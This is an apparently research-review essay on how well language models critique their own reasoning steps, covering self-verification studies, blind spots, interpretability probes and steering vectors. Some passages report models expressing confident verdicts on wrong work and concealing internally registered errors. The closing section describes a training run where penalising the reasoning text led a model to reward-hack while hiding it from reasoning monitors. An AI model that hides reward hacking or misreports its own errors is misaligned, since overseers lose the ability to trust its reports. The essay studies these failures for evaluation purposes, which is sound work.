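Suppose the model that answered 1 to √(x + 6) = x checks its own step 3, the claim that both roots satisfy the equation. If it made that claim because it treats √4 as either 2 or −2, the same mistake will make the claim look correct, whereas a reviewer that knows √4 is only 2 would catch the error.

Confidence in the answer adds to the problem by giving a model some reason to pass every step without examining it, because right answers usually come from sound steps. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, 18.8% of solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, as do all solutions with wrong answers. A model that gives its answer a 95% chance of being right should therefore expect the solution to contain an error about 23% of the time, compared with 59% at 50% confidence.

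A model could be a poor judge of its own steps for three reasons, each with different remedies. It may lack the knowledge needed to see an error, whoever wrote the step. It may accept arguments because they resemble those it would write itself. It may also be more lenient towards the same words when they appear as its own output.

| Cause | Does moving the solution to a new conversation help? | Does a different, equally able model help? |
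|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | No | Yes, if it knows what the author does not |
| Preference for familiar reasoning | No | Yes, if it reasons differently |
| Own-text effect | Yes | Yes |

Any of the three could explain why the proof writer in DeepSeekMath-V2 tended to pass its own flawed proofs.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer whenever it tries a problem, another look is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. On short science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

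Tan and colleagues also asked four models whether their own answers were true. They scored the replies by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors but only 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors.

Other models often don't share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is five times larger and may know more, but a smaller model can also help. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations scored 0.825 on that model's self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 raised the score to 0.845, slightly more than adding one on a Qwen model of the same size (0.836). The study shows how shared ignorance limits self-assessment,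 but its questions had short factual answers and no steps to mark, so it doesn't measure how often that ignorance hides a wrong step.

### Self-verification against cross-model verification

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. A verifier read a problem and a solution, reasoned in writing and gave one verdict on the answer. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families.

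Among the 21 models with post-training, better problem solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions that they or their family had written. With solutions from other families, they accepted a slightly smaller share. Lu and colleagues also calculated how much a verifier could help a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − solver's accuracy

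Verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when it checked solutions from a different model family. Post-training for reasoning made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems, but also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

Similarity between solver and verifier seems to affect verification even when the two models come from different families. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into numerical vectors that represent their meaning. The closer the two models' vectors were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. The trend was the same when they measured similarity by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text.

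The instructions called every solution "a student's answer" and gave no sign of who had written it, so the own-text effect can't explain these results. Lu and colleagues favour the explanation that models prefer familiar reasoning, but similar models would also accept each other's mistakes if they lacked the same knowledge.

Differences in solver ability could also account for part of the gap. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Its gain is 19 points for a solver that is right half the time, but only 5 points for one that is right 90% of the time, because there are fewer errors to filter out. A strong model that verifies itself is always checking a strong solver's work, whereas the cross-family average includes weak solvers. A strong solver's remaining errors also tend to be on harder problems, where any verifier is more likely to miss them.

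*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) altered reasoning traces on MMLU questions and tested whether models detected the changes. The models detected changes to their own traces about as well as changes to other models' traces, with no significant difference for any model. This is some evidence that models are not especially sensitive to their own reasoning. But detecting an alteration is a different task from detecting a genuine mistake. A model could detect alterations equally well in both kinds of trace and still be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

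### The self-correction blind spot

A chat model receives a conversation as labelled turns, some from the user and some from the model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in one or the other and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. The table gives the models' mean accuracy on three sets of errors, and the last column shows the result when Tsui added "Wait" after an error in the model's turn.

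| Errors | Model's turn | User's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Errors inserted into GSM8K solutions | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Errors from model-written solutions in PRM800K | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same models corrected far more of these errors when they appeared in the user's turn. But nobody asked the models to check anything, whereas a self-critique format requires a check after every step. When the error was in its own turn, a model only had to continue the text. Some models often ended the response without adding a word, so the blind spot includes failures to start checking.

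The effect of "Wait", which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, fits this explanation, and so does the training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the median response contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Even so, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction leave open the theoretical question of why producing a piece of text should make its errors harder to detect.

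The inserted errors also came from outside the models, so they are weak evidence about mistakes that follow from a model's own beliefs. Tsui therefore took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's turn. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge or were not told to check.

### When the model is asked to judge its own output

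In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to write patches for software problems and rate their correctness, then used the software's tests to check which patches worked. When GPT-5 saw its patches in a new conversation, its ratings distinguished working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the request came as a follow-up to the patch, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote the patch and the rating in one response. Its ratings rose mostly for patches that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats.

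Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference. In a related test on insecure code, average risk ratings in a new conversation usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The ratings fell when the patch appeared in the model's own output. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason at greater length did not consistently reduce this bias.

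Inline self-critiques put the work and its rating in a single response, which is the format that did worst. With an AUROC of 0.89, GPT-5 could still usually tell working patches from broken ones, so the own-text effect only weakened its judgement. These ratings covered whole patches, and a model that rates a whole patch too generously may not be equally generous about each line. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a related finding that a model becomes more confident in its earlier answer when it sees that answer. The same research found that models also give contrary advice too much weight, so the bias doesn't stop them from changing their answers.

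### Earlier reviews can change the next one

By the time an inline critic marks step 30, its context contains 29 of its own critiques. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether earlier reviews affect later ones. They gave each of three models a record of itself checking a solution and then being asked to repair it, and then had it judge a ProcessBench solution to a different problem.

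The review lowered false alarms on error-free solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length. False alarms fell for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions. Detection of faulty solutions also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points under the main wording, compared with having no earlier exchange. The review raised the models' cut-off for reporting an error but did not detectably change d′, a measure of their ability to tell faulty solutions from sound ones, though the test could have missed a small improvement.

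Reviews that reported an error made Ministral-3-14B more lenient than reviews of correct solutions did. This rules out the explanation that the model simply repeats its previous verdict, which would have made it more suspicious after finding an error.

Leniency helped here because the models raised too many false alarms. In a hand check of 50 of Ministral's false alarms, 82% were plainly wrong. Leniency could do harm in a self-critic that already approves most errors, as the Stepwise Think-Critique model did before reinforcement learning. The effect also doesn't appear in every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models because their false-alarm rates barely responded to changes in the instructions, and one of these models raised slightly more false alarms after a review. All the models judged whole solutions by other models, and the earlier reviews were of other problems,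 so the effect of earlier critiques within one solution remains untested.

### Confidence and critique ability can move in opposite directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split self-correction into two abilities. The confidence level (CL) is the share of right answers that stay right after the model reconsiders them. The critique score (CS) is the share of wrong answers that become right. Together they determine the new accuracy:

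new accuracy = old accuracy × CL + (1 − old accuracy) × CS

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.0% to 78.1% after self-correction. It kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8%), but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It had few wrong answers to fix and corrected only 23.9% of them, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

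A prompt can improve one ability while weakening the other. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. If a model changed its answers at random, its CL and CS scores would add up to 100%, so the last column shows how far Llama's total exceeds 100%.

| Prompt | CL | CS | CL + CS − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 15.8 |
| Encourage confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 5.0 |
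| Ask for errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 16.9 |

Asking the model to find errors more than doubled the share of wrong answers it fixed, but barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Since most of its answers were right to begin with, accuracy would fall from 62.3% to about 57.5%, though a developer who tracked only corrected errors would see an improvement.

Stepwise Think-Critique's reward produced a similar trade-off at the level of steps. However, CS differs from the detection rate because it requires a model to write the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. The trade-off can be avoided, because Yang and colleagues raised both scores above those of ordinary fine-tuning by training on examples in which right answers were kept and wrong ones corrected.

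### What reasoning models changed

Early studies suggested that models could not correct themselves. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 that proposed solutions, critiqued them and tried again. Its accuracy fell from 16% to 2% at colouring graphs so that connected points had different colours, but rose from 40% to 55% on a block-stacking task.

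In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so leniency was not its main problem there. Its critiques also often cited connections that did not exist. *CriticBench* (2024) reports that weaker models were sometimes better at judging a stronger model's answers than the stronger model itself.

Reasoning models now do much of their checking before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from distilled DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In Tsui's test, reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 12% with thinking mode off to 84% with it on.

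A low detection rate may not mean that a model is bad at checking. If the model has already repaired the mistakes it can recognise, the errors left in its final solution are the ones its checks missed, and a later self-critique may catch few of them. Errors in abandoned attempts would be easier to catch, so evaluators should report inline marks on those attempts separately from marks on the final argument.

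A model that checks its work while reasoning won't necessarily write a useful critique afterwards. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two distilled DeepSeek models to critique their finished AIME24 solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5% of cases. They then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples, many with critiques written by a model that knew whether the answer was right. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.4%, against 57.1% after ordinary training on the same questions. The training helped the model improve its answers, but the study didn't check whether its critiques identified the wrong steps.

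### How far evidence from other critics applies

The comparison closest to step marking comes from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*. They collected 1,236 long solutions by three reasoning models, and people labelled errors in each section, a group of steps that forms one subtask. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when critiquing its own solutions than when critiquing those of other reasoning models.

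Some of that gap could come from the errors themselves. Calculation errors made up only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors, but 17.9% of those by QwQ-32B-Preview, and a wrong calculation is often easy to check. A fairer comparison has two models critique both sets of solutions. If S(A, B) is critic A's score on B's solutions, then:

own-work penalty = [S(A, B) + S(B, A) − S(A, A) − S(B, B)] / 2

Errors that are harder to find in A's solutions lower both S(A, A) and S(B, A), so their effect cancels if it is about the same for both critics. He et al. report that reasoning models generally did worse when critiquing their own work. If that holds for both models in a pair, the penalty is positive and harder errors alone cannot explain it. The penalty could still come from gaps in knowledge that affect both a model's solutions and its critiques, or from a preference for familiar reasoning.

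A model's detection rate on other models' work therefore probably overstates how well it detects errors in its own, especially when it repeats an error consistently or marks its work in the same response. No single correction factor would fix this, because the 36% gap applies to one model's F1 score on sections, while the 64.5% blind spot measures unprompted correction. False-alarm rates are even harder to apply to a model's own work, because GPT-4 rejected correct colourings it had produced itself, and earlier reviews can make a critic more lenient.

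Findings about training carry over to self-critique better than the rates do, because a reward based only on the verdict ignores the critique's reasons no matter who wrote the solution. But a high score on other models' solutions shows only that a critic can find errors in those solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches were near-perfect, but GPT-5 judged the same patches less well in its own response. Developers therefore need to test self-labels on the model's own solutions, in the format the model will use for those labels.

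## Does the written critique show what the model detects internally?

A critic can invent an error, but it can also register a real one and still mark the step correct. Here "register" means only that the model's activations carry information about the error that it could use. Suppose a model marks step 3 of the equation example with a 1, adds 3 and −2 to get 1, and then gives 3 as its final answer with a line rejecting −2. The model dealt with the error somewhere between the mark and the answer, but the critique contains no sign of it. If this happens often, a low detection rate understates what the model can detect.

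### Recovering from an error without mentioning it

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in Qwen3-4B and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models write a long reasoning passage, then a separate final answer, which usually goes through the solution again more tidily.

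For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening lines of a reasoning passage, put an arithmetic error in the earliest plausible calculation and stopped there. The model under test continued as if the lines were its own. A small model then checked both the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer against the reference answer.

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued from this error, calculated that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20. Its final answer then gave 3 + 4 = 7, 9 eggs and $18, without mentioning the earlier figures.

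The R1 models did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in its final answer in another 20.1%. On MATH problems, it explicitly corrected 81.9% of the errors.

Phan and colleagues call the silent version hidden self-correction. But they never asked the models to mark any steps, and the models might have pointed out the error if asked. The paper's results on easy problems support this possibility. Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the largest model's hidden corrections on GSM8K from 74% to 30%, because the model fixed more errors openly. On MATH, the same cue made almost no difference.

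### Detecting the error or solving the problem again

A model could also be right because it had memorised the answer, or because it ignored the faulty reasoning and started over. The table shows how often hidden self-correction occurred on GSM8K when Phan and colleagues changed the set-up to test these explanations.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
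| Problems rewritten with new numbers and names | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden, faulty reasoning visible | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Final answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasoning stops right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |

The rewritten problems have new answers, so memorised answers can't explain the result. Hiding the question may not stop a model from solving the problem again, because the faulty reasoning can still contain the information it needs. In the egg problem, that reasoning includes the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the $2 price, which are enough to find the answer. The control shows that the models can work from the faulty text, but they may be redoing its sums. The last row also fits this explanation, since Qwen3-4B recovers four times as often when it sees less of the faulty working.

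A model that routinely recalculates 3 + 4 when writing up its answer will get 7 whether or not it detected that 6 was wrong. If it didn't, a mark of 1 on the faulty step in its self-critique would be an ordinary missed error, not the omission of an error it had detected.

### What the probe reads

Phan and colleagues looked for error detection inside the models by pairing two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. In one run the model reasoned normally and correctly, and in the other it recovered from an inserted error, so both ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the words of the final answer and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of run apart. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.998 on GSM8K and 0.996 on MATH.

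However, the runs differ in more than whether the model corrected an error. One has wrong reasoning in its context, with opening lines written by GPT-5, while the other has only the model's own correct text. A probe could separate them almost perfectly just by detecting the unusual context.

Phan and colleagues tested this by applying the same probe to runs in which the model never recovered from the inserted error. If the probe detected only recovery, it should have classified almost none of these runs as recovered. It classified 64% to 68% of them that way, along with about 99% of the runs that did recover. Phan and colleagues compare the 64% to 68% with the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that the probe captures critique. But a probe this accurate classifies very few normal runs as recovered, so the inserted error must account for much of the signal even when the model corrects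 nothing. Hiding the question lowered the figure for unrecovered runs of the largest model to 34%, so the error in the context isn't the whole explanation.

They then trained a second probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, all of which had inserted errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH. The two groups no longer differ in whether the context contains an inserted error, but they do differ in whether the final answer is right. The probe also uses activations from the final answer, where the model may already have written a correct calculation such as "3 + 4 = 7". A better test of hidden detection would use activations from the end of the reasoning, before the answer begins.

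### Adding the critique vector

The average difference between the two kinds of run gives a direction in the model's activations, which Phan and colleagues call the critique vector:

v = average activation in recovered runs − average activation in normal runs

They add it to the activations h at one layer as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less critical. The words the vector promotes most include "Wait" and "however" in the largest R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

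On ProcessBench, setting α to 1 improved error detection by about 5% and raised F1 by 2.1 to 2.4 points, while setting it to −1 lowered F1 by 1.8 to 4.9 points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of flawed reasoning examples that extends beyond mathematics, setting α to 1 raised F1 by 1.2 to 7.5 points. A control that added the model's input representation of the word "wrong" had small effects in inconsistent directions.

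These experiments give better evidence than the probe because they change what the models report. But the vector may make a model more likely to flag errors without making it better at distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones. Qwen3-4B, for example, also rejected more correct solutions. About 65% of ProcessBench's solutions contain an error, so a critic that flags too few errors can gain accuracy just by flagging more.

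On the two hardest ProcessBench subsets, subtracting a vector derived from MATH problems lowered the largest model's F1 by 27 points, while adding it raised F1 by at most 5. Some of the loss could be general damage from disturbing the model's activations, and adding random vectors of the same length would show how much.

ProcessBench tests how well models judge other models' work. In another test, the models continued from errors inserted into their own reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy in this test on GSM8K was 77% without the vector, nearly 90% with it added and slightly above 50% with it subtracted. On ordinary MATH problems, adding the vector changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points.

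### Errors the model made itself

Hidden self-correction becomes very rare when nobody inserts an error. At most 1.9% of solutions on GSM8K and 0.4% on MATH had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. These percentages are shares of all solutions, most of which had no wrong conclusion to correct. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its GSM8K solutions and still gave the right answer in 1.9% of all solutions, so it corrected about 11% of its wrong conclusions. The other three models corrected 5% to 9% of theirs.

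Even by this fairer measure, the R1 models recovered from inserted errors five to eleven times as often as from their own. Phan and colleagues infer that the models don't use their critique ability unless someone inserts an error. The two sets of errors also differ in difficulty. An inserted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 appears in a problem that the model can usually solve. The model's own wrong conclusions remained after all the checking it did while reasoning, and many may be self-consistent errors of the kind Tan and colleagues describe, which the model would make again on a second attempt.

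An evaluator could tell these explanations apart with problems that a model usually, but not always, solves. They would cut off a failed attempt just after the first error and have the model continue from there several times. Frequent recovery would suggest that inserted errors are easier to fix. If the model rarely recovered, models would probably be reacting to text they would not have written.

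The same doubt applies to any test of self-labels that relies on inserted errors. Paraphrased steps control for unfamiliar wording, but the wrong sum itself may also be one the model would rarely write. An error-free opening by GPT-5 would be a useful control. If the critic flags steps in that opening too, or the probe classifies them as recovered, it is responding to the source of the text.

### Do correctness probes track the step or the coming answer?

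In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on errors that models made naturally. They used a Gemini model to find each intermediate answer in a reasoning passage and judge whether it was right. To train a probe to predict whether an answer would be right before it appeared, they gave every paragraph leading up to the answer the same label as the answer. A paragraph with a false step was therefore labeled right if the next answer was right, and a sound paragraph was labeled wrong if the next answer was wrong. These labels train the probe to predict whether the next answer will be right, rather than whether the current paragraph is sound.

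The probes' estimates are useful as forecasts, since their predicted probabilities were mostly within about 10 percentage points of the observed success rates. But a probe trained on one model's GSM8K solutions had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it hadn't learned a general sign of correctness.

Zhang and colleagues also stopped the model as soon as the probe predicted with high confidence that an intermediate answer was correct. On MATH, the model then wrote 24% less text, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without the early stop, the model had kept writing checks when its activations already predicted a correct answer. Written doubt, like written approval, can therefore be a poor guide to the model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right.

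In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that models conceal errors. They trained probes to predict whether a solution's final answer was wrong. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems, and the probes for four other models had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85. Yet the models' stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models detect their errors internally but express confidence in their wrong solutions.

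One of Yuan and colleagues' results weakens this reading. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.79 after only the first step, before any error appeared in the text, so at that point it must have been predicting failure rather than detecting an error. The prediction isn't based only on the problem's difficulty, because wrong attempts generally got higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem. The difference was small for a 14-billion-parameter model and not significant for a reasoning-trained model.

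As evidence of concealment, they report that a classifier using only the words of the first step had an AUROC of 0.59, 0.20 below the probe's. This gap depends on how good the text classifier is. Subhnil and colleagues gave theirs eleven features of the whole solution, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared. It reached 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.81 for their probe on both. Their study used different models and longer texts, but it suggests that a careful reader may be able to see much of what a probe predicts.

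Subhnil and colleagues then tested whether probes can locate the step that makes a solution fail, which they define as the step from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. No single probe located this step better than a rule that guessed a late position using only the solution's length. Even a probe trained to locate the step did worse than this rule in all ten runs on the smaller model.

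Their probe of final-answer correctness also missed 81% of the larger model's solutions with such a step, giving them at least a 50% chance of being right at the end. It gave lower scores at the failing step than at similar positions elsewhere, so the activations carry some information about the step's location. But this step is where the model loses a realistic chance of success, which may not be where it makes its first false statement, so even a probe that found the step perfectly would be tracking the chance of success.

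### A model whose written verdict follows a real check

The clearest case of a written verdict that depends on an internal check comes from a much simpler task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, writing "not 28" after each failure and "this works" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.

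These verdicts resemble self-labels, and a probe predicted them with over 90% accuracy in most layers. When Lee and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations, the model could label a failed attempt a success, or the reverse. They also found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words, attended strongly to the target number when the model reached it. Switching off as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising a correct result.

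The written verdict here depends on a comparison with the target, so it is causally faithful to that extent. But the comparison checks only the result of the calculation, not whether the calculation was sound. If the model miscalculated 40 − 14 + 20 as 28 instead of 46, the result would match the target of 28 and the model would still write "this works". The model has learned a real check of the outcome, but its instructions included the correct outcome, which a model solving an ordinary problem does not have.

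None of these probes was trained on whether a step is correct. Such a probe is possible, since a 2026 study by Ni and others, cited by Subhnil and colleagues, estimated step correctness from activations. To find errors that a model detects but leaves out of its critique, an evaluator could train a probe on held-out step labels, apply it to solutions that reach the right answer, and look for wrong steps that the probe flags but the model labeled correct. Even then, the probe would show only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

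Yuan and colleagues found that such information can be hard to use. Removing their error direction from the activations changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points. For the smaller model, choosing among 12 solutions by the probe's score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. The critique vector's small effect on ordinary MATH problems fits these results.

### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

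Research on written reasoning in general has had mixed results. Studies from 2023, which Yuan and colleagues review, found that irrelevant cues could steer a model's explanations and that cutting its reasoning short often left the answer unchanged. The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier suggest that whether written reasoning matches what the model does internally depends on the task. Claude misdescribed how it added two numbers but not how it took a square root, and models seem to settle on an answer early mainly when the question is easy.

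*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether activations from a model's reasoning carry a usable result by moving them, one at a time, into a run in which the model answered directly. On average, 17% of them produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some single activations therefore carry enough information for the model to answer correctly, but most don't.

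In the normal runs by Phan and colleagues, the reasoning and the final answer were both right or both wrong in at least 97% of cases, which looks reassuring by comparison. But a critique is less closely connected to the model's work than the reasoning is, because a model can write a 1 after a step without using the sentence that explains the 1.

### What happened when training penalised the text

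Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, but hacking-related features in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

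In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that penalizing the reasoning text caused the drop. The percentages don't apply to self-critique, because the run was small and produced no released model, and taking a shortcut is different from making an algebra mistake.

The risk does carry over wherever training discourages written objections. Critic-CoT's filter, for example, removes both valid and false objections to solutions that reach the right answer. A model trained on the remaining critiques could learn not to mention errors in such solutions, even if its activations represent them. Its false-alarm rate would fall and its marks would agree better with the final answers, so the developer would see an improvement unless someone had labelled the steps independently.
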